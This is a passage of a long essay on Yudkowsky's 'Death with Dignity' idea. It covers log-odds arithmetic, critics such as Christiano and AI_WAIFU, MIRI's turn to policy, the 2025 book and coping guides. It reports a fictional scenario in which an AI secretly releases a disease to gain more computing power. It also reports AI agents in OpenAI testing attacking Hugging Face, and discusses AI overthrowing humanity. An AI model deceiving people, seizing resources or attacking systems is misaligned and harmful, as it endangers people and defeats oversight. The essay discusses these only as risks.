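| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Every row adds one bit of dignity, but the bit that starts from 50 per cent raises the chance of survival by about 167 times as much as the one that starts from 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky called the S-shaped graph behind these figures the "logistic success curve". It is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. He thought humanity was near the bottom, where even good work raises the chance of survival so little that people get discouraged. If they measure in bits, the curve becomes a straight line and they can see the work as progress.

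Bits also add up, so ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, which would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1 per cent to just over 50 per cent. But the measure can't help anyone who thinks survival is strictly impossible, because doubling a chance of zero leaves it at zero. Yudkowsky's joke about doubling the chance "from 0% to 0%" works only because he rounded both figures down.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disliked most of the post's wording and disagreed with most of its factual claims. Yudkowsky had dismissed Christiano's own research in it as having no chance of working. But Christiano liked the idea of counting in log-odds, because it lets people who disagree about the total danger agree about the value of a piece of work. For example, he said, a great advance in understanding what an AI knows might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20 to 10 per cent and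 Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98 per cent. The percentages make them seem to disagree about whether the advance was important, but their estimated odds of survival improve by similar amounts, about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

Another commenter compared this to trying to open a combination lock in the dark, where learning the first digit is the same amount of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten.

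### When bits and probabilities disagree

If a person has one overall estimate of humanity's chances, ranking actions by log-odds always gives the same order as ranking them by probability, because a higher chance of survival means higher log-odds. The rankings can differ when someone holds several theories about the world, calculates how many bits an action would add under each, and averages the results.

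Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor thinks two models of AI are equally likely. Humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 per cent under the pessimistic model and 50 per cent under the optimistic one. Project A would add two bits, but only if the pessimistic model is right, while Project B would add one bit, but only if the optimistic model is right.

| | Chance on the pessimistic model | Chance on the optimistic model | Average bits gained | Overall chance of survival |
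|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.1% | 50% | 0 | 25.05% |
| Project A | 0.4% | 50% | 1 | 25.2% |
| Project B | 0.1% | 66.7% | 0.5 | 33.4% |

Project A gains more bits on average, but Project B adds more than fifty times as much to the overall chance of survival. A donor who wants people to live should choose B. The log-odds of the overall chance would also favour B, so the error comes from averaging the bits.

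One commenter on the post found that somebody trying to maximise average log-odds could have a reason not to learn humanity's chance of survival. This is the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted from dignity. Suppose that the chance is either 0.1 or 1 per cent, with equal probability, and that a study would show which. Before the study, the overall chance is 0.55 per cent, or about −7.5 bits of log-odds. Afterwards it will be about −10.0 or −6.6 bits, which average −8.3. The study changes only what people know, yet it lowers the expected log-odds by 0.8 bits.

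He replied that log-odds were a guide for the short term. A gambler who expects many more bets should aim for steady proportional gains rather than stake everything on a 51 per cent chance of doubling his money, because a loss would shut him out of the later bets. Similarly, Yudkowsky said, people near the bottom of the curve should collect improvements that build on each other, though their long-run goal is to raise the probability of survival itself. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes dignity a rule of thumb for choosing the next step, which people should drop when it conflicts with the chance of survival.

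Yudkowsky explained how hard he was working in terms of the probability of survival. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when that probability seemed to be around 50 per cent, and that he was now taking some time off. This makes sense if a bit is worth 167 times as much in the middle of the curve, but measured strictly by dignity, a bit in 2022 was worth as much as any other.

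### Comfortable assumptions, lies and desperate schemes

The same arithmetic gives some support to a habit Yudkowsky wanted to stop, which is acting as if a hopeful model were true because everyone is dead otherwise. For someone 99 per cent sure of the pessimistic model in the example above, gaining one bit on that model adds about 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. Gaining one bit on the optimistic model adds 16.7 points if that model is right, and since it has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, this comes to 0.17 points overall.

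Yudkowsky's main answer was that if people survive against the odds, it will be for reasons they did not choose in advance. A lucky surprise may come, but it probably won't be the one somebody has staked everything on. The people who can use it will be those who kept looking at the real situation.

Yudkowsky also thought that nobody stops at one such assumption. Each time an unpleasant fact turns up, people are tempted to assume it is false because otherwise all would be lost. Four assumptions with a 20 per cent chance each leave a 0.16 per cent chance that all of them hold. He wrote that people who reason this way rarely keep count of their assumptions. He also distrusted estimates of success in an untested field, claiming that a plan which seems to have a 40 per cent chance there has none in practice. He compared the field with rocketry and computer security but offered no data. Taken literally,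 his rule would exclude most attempts at anything new.

These arguments do not rule out working on the hopeful case. Yudkowsky objected to pretending that this case was likely, and a person can spend a year on a project that will help only if the optimists are right while still believing that they are probably wrong.

Yudkowsky opposed lying to others just as firmly. When another imaginary questioner suggested keeping everyone calm, or exaggerating the hope to raise money, he replied that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with each other. If an unexpected chance then appeared, the liars would have to persuade people to act on the truth after years of telling them something else. He also advised against running through the streets shouting about doom, because others would then associate the belief with people who can't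 control themselves.

His argument against drastic measures was partly moral. He allowed that an unethical act that would really save the world might pose a hard choice, but he saw no such act available. He thought the schemes he had heard would fail, and the people behind them would have abandoned their ethics for nothing. He wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He compared such schemes to robbing a bank to give money to the poor. Someone who thinks only of the grateful poor overlooks other consequences, including the robber's likely arrest, the cost to other depositors and the loss of trust.

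A commenter tested this by proposing that people work together to halt the supply of computer chips, or even to set chip technology back by some years. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work and whether the world would survive after the few years it gained. When the commenter admitted that the odds were low, Yudkowsky answered that the plan was then to do the bad thing and almost certainly have everyone die anyway. The commenter thought that people should break moral rules for even a one in 100,000 improvement. Someone else replied that few people can tell a tiny improvement from a tiny harm, which is a strong reply because an error much smaller than one per cent would be enough to make such a plan a mistake.

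### Does it amount to giving up?

Yudkowsky's first imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky answers, and asks how accepting death would increase the log-odds of survival. He writes that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity, and that he sees no reason to stop regretting the death of his planet.

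This did not satisfy a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity was "on an emotional level" the same as giving up, whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action. AI_WAIFU argued that few people would work as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted, and that the goal would probably leave people feeling doomed and doing nothing useful about it. AI_WAIFU also imagined looking back from a world that had survived, and did not want to remember having adopted such a goal.

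The formal definition does not resolve this complaint, which is about how the words affect people who hear them. Other commenters made the same point using the example of patients. Someone who asks doctors not to resuscitate them may be choosing a dignified death, but is not maximising their chance of survival.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* makes a clearer case for the slogan than Yudkowsky's own post. It notes that people who think they have no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some actions would be better than others. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but a false belief affects other beliefs and leads to poor decisions. Or they could change the goal from survival to improving the odds of survival. The odds can improve by any amount, so there is always something to achieve, whereas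 survival is all or nothing. Soldiers in a hopeless battle make this change when they stop expecting rescue and resolve to fight to their last breath.

Changing the goal has its own risk because people may come to care about the substitute itself, as Project A shows. The risk is smaller if they remember why they adopted the substitute.

Readers reacted very differently. One wrote that the post, together with a technical report, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Another wrote that they couldn't stop feeling terrible and were going drinking. A MIRI colleague liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's comment. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and he advised people to try both attitudes and keep whichever worked. Nobody has run a trial of the slogan like those of dignity therapy, so there is no good evidence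 on how often it helps. It seems safest as a private aid for people who already find it useful, and it was a poor choice for a public message.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who was also working on the problem, accepted the strategy but proposed a different name for it in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022). He pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" brought up results about terminally ill people ending their lives. His alternative, "play to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage, so she should work out which cards could still save her and play as if one of them will come, while knowing that it probably won't.

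Ladish thought that playing to outs kept the honest view of the odds while focusing attention on winning. In his view, people could hope for a good future and still face very low probabilities. He said he did not know of any outs, so for now playing to them meant looking for them, for example by searching for alignment methods, finding talented researchers or working on policies that would allow more time.

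The most common objection was that a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas in real life nobody has a list of all the outs, and some of those people think they have will turn out to be worthless. One commenter suggested that anyone adopting the slogan should first imagine somebody screaming this at them until they fully absorb it. A person convinced they have found the only out may ruin others they never noticed. For example, a group that believes only sabotage can delay AI might act on that belief and discredit everyone urging governments to regulate, which may have been a better chance than its own. Another commenter feared that a hundred people playing to different outs, with no common leadership, would get in each other's way.

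Ladish replied that finding outs was no harder than finding ways to increase dignity, since both require a plan that might work. He was more worried that people had stopped looking for plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that their motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. A critic answered that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve alignment, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many helpful ones. Ladish thought such people were usually bad at carrying out their plans, citing Aum Shinrikyo, but that Japanese cult still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

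One reader defended "dignity" as a test that people can apply. When two plans both appear to have no chance, many people who can't tell which is likelier to save the world can still tell which is more dignified, for instance by noticing that one depends on lying. The test is only as reliable as their sense of dignity, which varies from person to person.

"Play to your outs" is good advice for someone who has found a real out. Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" is more helpful to someone who hasn't found one and so needs a reason to keep learning and avoid doing harm.

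### Dignity when no minds remain

The commenter who favoured breaking moral rules had a deeper objection, that dignity exists in human minds and so will not matter if humans and their descendants die out. On this view, only the outcome counts, however hard people tried.

Another reader pointed out that this objection does not apply to the formal definition. If dignity is measured by the odds of survival, then caring about dignity already means caring about what happens. The objection does apply to the tombstone, because after an extinction nobody would be left to admire the people who gave the warning or despise those who ignored it.

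Still, the people who try are alive while they are trying, like the last generation in Samuel Scheffler's infertility scenario. A researcher who tells the truth to a frightened colleague in 2022 has treated that colleague with respect, whether or not anyone is alive in 2050. If no one is, the act loses any value that depended on others knowing about it later. The objection also doesn't support the commenter's conclusion, because if only the outcome counts, a reckless scheme is wrong simply because it makes extinction more likely.

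### Hal Finney and the solstice speech

Some of the people who had been debating Yudkowsky's post gather each winter solstice, put out candles one by one, and sit for a minute in the dark. *Dying Outside, Part 2*, a speech for the 2022 ceremony, combines writings by the programmer Hal Finney, an email from Max More about Finney's death, and a commentary apparently by the writer Scott Alexander.

Finney had ALS, a motor neurone disease. In 2009 he described his voice weakening and his hands losing strength. By 2013 he was almost completely paralysed, breathed and ate through tubes, and controlled his computer with his eyes. He could still write programs, at perhaps a fiftieth of his old speed, and was close to releasing one. He called his life very satisfying and said he was comfortable with his legacy.

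He had decided that he did not want doctors to keep him alive once he could no longer communicate. In August 2014 he and his wife travelled to Arizona, where staff made sure that he was unconscious and removed his ventilator. He died on 28 August. A team from Alcor, a company that stores bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, began work at once. According to the speech, prediction markets gave him a 6 per cent chance of making it.

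The commentator says he hates the "death with dignity" framing, and that he officially agrees with Christiano and others who think humanity's chances are fairly good. But he admits the phrase has "a way of clearing the mind", and finds it weird that people have connected the debate with literally dying with dignity. He admires Finney for changing his beliefs by the right amount. Finney neither denied that he was dying nor sank into despair, but worked out what he could still do and did it. The speech ends with lines adapted from an essay by C. S. Lewis about the atomic bomb, which express the hope that people will be working, teaching, bathing the children and playing darts when the bomb comes.

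Finney's example answers part of AI_WAIFU's complaint, because accepting that he would probably die did not stop him from arranging his death to keep a small chance of coming back. But Finney could be comfortable with his legacy because other people would go on using his programs and his wife and friends would remember him, and Yudkowsky's readers might not have that comfort.

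## 2023 to 2026: public warnings and public records about AI

### MIRI turns to the public

When Yudkowsky proposed dying with dignity, MIRI had no plan that its leaders believed in. In December 2020 Nate Soares had written that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and the staff spent much of the next two years looking for something better. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a new strategy, under which MIRI would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research (MIRI 2024).

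MIRI had changed direction before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far more about it. Failing that, it wanted governments at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. Its communication work was meant to support this policy work. Research would continue, but MIRI doubted that it could succeed in time unless governments slowed the companies down. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

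Until shortly before, MIRI had thought the obstacles to such a treaty so obvious that a technical solution looked more promising. It changed its mind because it lost further hope in a technical solution and because the public reacted better than the staff had expected. It lost hope partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

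MIRI wrote that its new plan, policy work, seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Someone who measures progress in log-odds would reason the same way, because the best available plan can still be likely to fail.

One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium and long term. She wanted technical arguments for government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies, and expected these to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that much regulation would come within one to three years.

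A reader raised the more basic objection that perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, until Einstein dropped the assumption that it had to exist. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a problem is hopeless, and widespread hopelessness may discourage the people who would have solved it. This is a good argument for keeping some researchers at work on new ideas, but a less persuasive one against seeking a treaty, since a treaty would give those researchers more time.

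Another reader worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, people might stop listening to MIRI about anything. Someone replied that MIRI should still say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky had taken the same position in 2022, when he argued against exaggerating hope to keep people calm.

### A book that ends with instructions

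In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for readers new to the subject. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everybody on Earth will die. They define a superintelligence as an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. The middle of the book is a fictional story in which an AI secretly releases a disease that only it can treat, and only partly. People then give it more and more computing power in the hope of a cure.

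Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* gives the title of chapter 14 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as "Where There's Life, There's Hope". The book's authors want governments to ban the training of the most advanced models, take control of the specialised chips, and monitor one another's compliance. They accept that enforcing this might require military force. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, by a lay reader from rural Spain, the last chapter ends by asking politicians to regulate computing power and negotiate treaties, journalists to investigate the risk, and citizens to campaign without despairing.

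Reviewers disagreed about how hopeful the book was. *Book Review*, written largely for people who already knew the arguments, called it a message of hope because it says humanity can choose a different path. The Spanish reader suspected that the authors did not expect anyone to carry out their proposals, and had listed them only because they followed from the earlier chapters. In a footnote, he wondered whether he was being too cynical, since countries had cooperated to protect the ozone layer and limit nuclear and chemical weapons. Ethics Unwrapped shared the authors' alarm about the people building AI, but not their optimism that a campaign could stop them.

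The Spanish reader's suspicion is partly fair. He points out that the authors say little about how rival governments would agree or what would stop one of them from cheating. But the authors could believe that a treaty is unlikely and still sincerely want one. Bourgon had said nearly the same thing about MIRI's policy work.

The case for a treaty also depends on whether the forecast is right. Lawfare's reviewer considered the book's central thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If smaller disasters happen before then, governments may take warnings more seriously while they can still act. MIRI allowed for this in 2024, when it argued that policy work rejected at the time could become useful after a major accident that people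 survived.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives a simpler reason to write for the public. It reports that 66 per cent of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20 per cent had never heard of it, so most people had probably never come across the argument. A clear account could inform them even if it persuaded few experts.

### A march with a condition

The authors also ask readers to pledge, on the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page of the book's website, to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they say a large march can be very powerful but a small one can send the wrong message. If too few people sign up, they will try something else.

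*Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, by the designer of the pledge page, presents the scheme as an answer to doubts about whether small protests achieve anything. Signers commit to travel to Washington only if pledges reach 100,000, so none of them will end up there with a few dozen others. The condition also lowers the expected cost of pledging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trip would cost someone $400 and that she sees a one in fifty chance of the pledges reaching 100,000. Signing then costs her $8 on average.

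The organisers of this march would rather not march than march without effect. The philosopher Thomas Hill, by contrast, had defended protests that express the right values even when they change nothing. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 per cent of the number required, and another 1,896 had asked for news of this march or others. The organisers had said that reaching the required number might take months or years, but the campaign was still far from a mass movement.

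### Surrender or a change of mind?

MIRI's later actions show that the 2022 post was not an announcement that it was giving up. Its leaders said at the time that they were not, and they then retrained the organisation for a new kind of work. The 2024 update repeats that giving up would be a mistake.

Yudkowsky and MIRI changed their minds about how to help. In 2022 Yudkowsky had advised against shouting about doom in the streets. An orderly march of 100,000 people is different, but it relies on strangers to respond sensibly, and in 2022 he had little evidence that they would. The reaction to his TIME article gave him some. MIRI's view of the odds changed only slightly. In 2024 it described the situation as bleak, but a little less bleak than a year earlier.

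Oyneg Shabes made a similar change in the spring of 1942, when its members put aside their study of ghetto life to send reports abroad. Their case was much easier to make, because Szlama Ber Winer had seen the gas vans at Chełmno and buried the dead. Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about something that has not happened and that many informed people do not expect, so a politician who doubts them is doubting a prediction rather than eyewitness testimony.

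MIRI's record also doesn't settle AI_WAIFU's complaint about what the slogan would do to the people who read it. MIRI's staff are a poor test of that, because they were already committed to the work and were paid to continue it.

### Advice on living with the forecast

Most of those readers did not run organisations. They had jobs and families and wanted to know how to live if Yudkowsky was right. In April 2025 Ruby, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. He had written a shorter guide in 2022, when several events that April made many people much more pessimistic, but had come to think it was incomplete.

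Ruby compares his situation to loving someone who has a terminal illness and an uncertain number of years left, except that he and everyone he loves have the illness. He had become a father the year before and was not sure his daughter would live to be a teenager.

His method has two steps, adapted from acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy. The first is to allow painful feelings without fighting them. He says this means accepting the feelings but not the situation, which he still wants to change. The second is to pursue whatever good is still possible. He writes that someone who has lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would not burn the last thousand.

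He also thinks a person may change how they feel by learning something true or by improving the situation, but not by believing something false or by never thinking about the danger. He considers avoiding the thought as serious a mistake as believing something false, since someone who never thinks about a danger will behave much like someone who doesn't believe in it.

Ruby noticed that pessimism can be comfortable too. He feels tempted to raise his estimate of the danger, because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and bad news hurts less when he has no hope. He resists this and says he can't rule out a 3 or 5 per cent chance that things will go well. Anyone who expects a catastrophe can drift into certainty because waiting is painful, even when certainty doesn't excuse them from any work.

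The guide is less clear about how hard to work. Ruby thinks a good person would not retire to the countryside while a chance remains, but he also thinks it makes little sense to sacrifice as much when effort barely changes the odds. He calls his own work "creating space for miracles", meaning putting people in a position to use good luck if it comes. That is close to what Yudkowsky meant by dignity in 2021.

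Ozy interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it (*Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*). Matthew Gray, a board member of the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, said he already had two terminal conditions, ageing and multiple sclerosis, and that AI was a third. Ozy objected that someone who expects to live another 47 years would be upset to learn she had only five left. The interviewees answered that she had never been sure of the 47, because a car crash, cancer or nuclear war could have killed her at any time.

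This is reasonable consolation for one's own death, but it leaves out what Samuel Scheffler thought mattered most. People who die of old age expect others to live on and continue what they cared about. A commenter on Ozy's post made the same objection. He had problems to solve and results to write up, and he liked to think that people would remember the work after he died. If an AI was going to consume everything humans had made, it all seemed "a bit pointless". He said he would drop paid work and focus on his own projects if he knew he had only a few years, but he didn't know, so he still had to look for a job.

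Many people with such worries say nothing about them. *Feelings about the end of the world* gives several reasons: nobody has a script for the subject, people fear sounding crazy or callous, and above all the author finds it too horrible to think about and does not want to upset others. This silence can leave people to deal with the worry alone, but guides like Ruby's at least show them that others have the same trouble.

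### Who still speaks of dignity

In a companion piece to the guide, Ruby commented on nine other people's approaches. He wrote that Yudkowsky's "basically works for me", because he really wants dignity and pursuing it should improve the odds. He would have put the log-odds definition of dignity much earlier in the post, so that nobody could think it meant giving up.

He was less sure about Jeffrey Ladish's alternative, "play to your outs". He doubted that many people can believe a plan will almost certainly fail and still feel motivated by the prospect of its success. He suspected that those who manage it have actually adopted the goal of playing as well as possible, which he called dignity points under another name. He is probably right that the two slogans have much the same effect on people who take them seriously, though they differ more in what they suggest to someone hearing them for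 the first time.

Ruby also used his own experience to consider whether it helps to imagine looking back on an attempt. When his wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he would not regret something he could have tried and hadn't. She recovered. He could picture the same attitude working for the end of civilisation, but only if he could look back on it afterwards, which nobody could do after an extinction.

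MIRI seems to have moved away from the phrase. The page about the march does not use it, and MIRI's 2024 update quotes Yudkowsky's 2021 remark about preparing for an unknown miracle but stops just before he says that this means trying to die with more dignity. MIRI may have cut the line only to save space, but it also had good reason to avoid words that its own supporters found confusing, since it was asking senators for a treaty.

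In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explains how he copes. As a fiction writer, he finds it a cliché for a character to go mad because the world is ending, and he considers it "beneath my dignity" to become that character. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him, and he simply decides to stay sane. He warns that hardly anyone will be able to copy these methods. He still uses the word "dignity", but here it means a standard for his own behaviour, and he does not mention bits or humanity's odds.

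A commenter pointed out that avoiding madness does not tell anyone what to do. A person who found meaning in hoping to leave a mark on the world may not know how to go on if the world will not survive. The reply was a "base plan" of staying still and dying quietly, to be replaced as soon as she thought of something better. This works as a joke about how low the bar is, but it does not help someone who has lost her reason for preferring one plan to another.

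The essay also shows that Yudkowsky's temperament is an awkward fit for MIRI's new strategy. In his book, Yudkowsky asks journalists to investigate the danger, yet in the essay he writes that the journalists who ask how he is coping have no hope of understanding the answer. Another commenter thought such a journalist might be offering him a real opportunity to influence the debate, and that it would not be sane to throw it away. Some of those journalists did want only a story about a tormented man, but a campaign that depends on public opinion should not assume this of all of them.

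### Records for people who can still act

In June 2025 two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, an online collection of reported concerns about the company's leadership, culture and governance. State officials in California and Delaware were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure and had the legal power to act on this evidence at once. The collection was also a warning to the general public. Most of the material was already public, and the collection was valuable because it brought scattered reports together, much as Oyneg Shabes did when it connected the deportation from Lublin with the earlier killings.

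Public resignation statements by AI company employees serve mainly as warnings. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also told the colleagues who were staying that the world was counting on them. Such statements carry weight because the writer worked inside the company, but they rarely include documents that an outsider could check.

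In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from these terms. Until then, the former employees who spoke publicly were disproportionately those prepared to lose money, and nobody can tell how many others would have agreed or disagreed with them.

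In July 2026 employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Judging by its title, it concerns how fast companies develop the most advanced systems. Companies and governments can still change that pace, so the letter belongs with the warnings.

Records of particular incidents are better evidence. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack in August 2026. Developers and regulators can use these reports to prevent similar attacks, and a court or an official inquiry could use them to decide who was responsible. Readers can also compare the accounts, as historians can with the separate collections on the Ukrainian pogroms, though the value of the comparison depends on how much of OpenAI's data METR and Redwood could access.

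All these documents are written for people who are alive now and able to do something. That makes sense if Yudkowsky is right, because the catastrophe he expects would leave no human readers, and the AI might not preserve the records. It also makes sense for people who expect a smaller disaster. They would want investigators to know afterwards who had been warned and of what, and a widely copied public document is much more likely to survive than one in a cellar.

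Ruby's guide mentions another kind of record, a letter his wife wrote to their infant daughter. She wrote that she did not know whether they could offer the girl a good world, or one that would last much longer, but that they could offer her "a house filled with love". Israel Lichtenstein also wrote about his small daughter, but he addressed strangers because he expected her to die with him. Ruby expects the end within a decade or two, so even on his forecast his daughter has a fair chance of reaching seven or eight, when she could read her letter.
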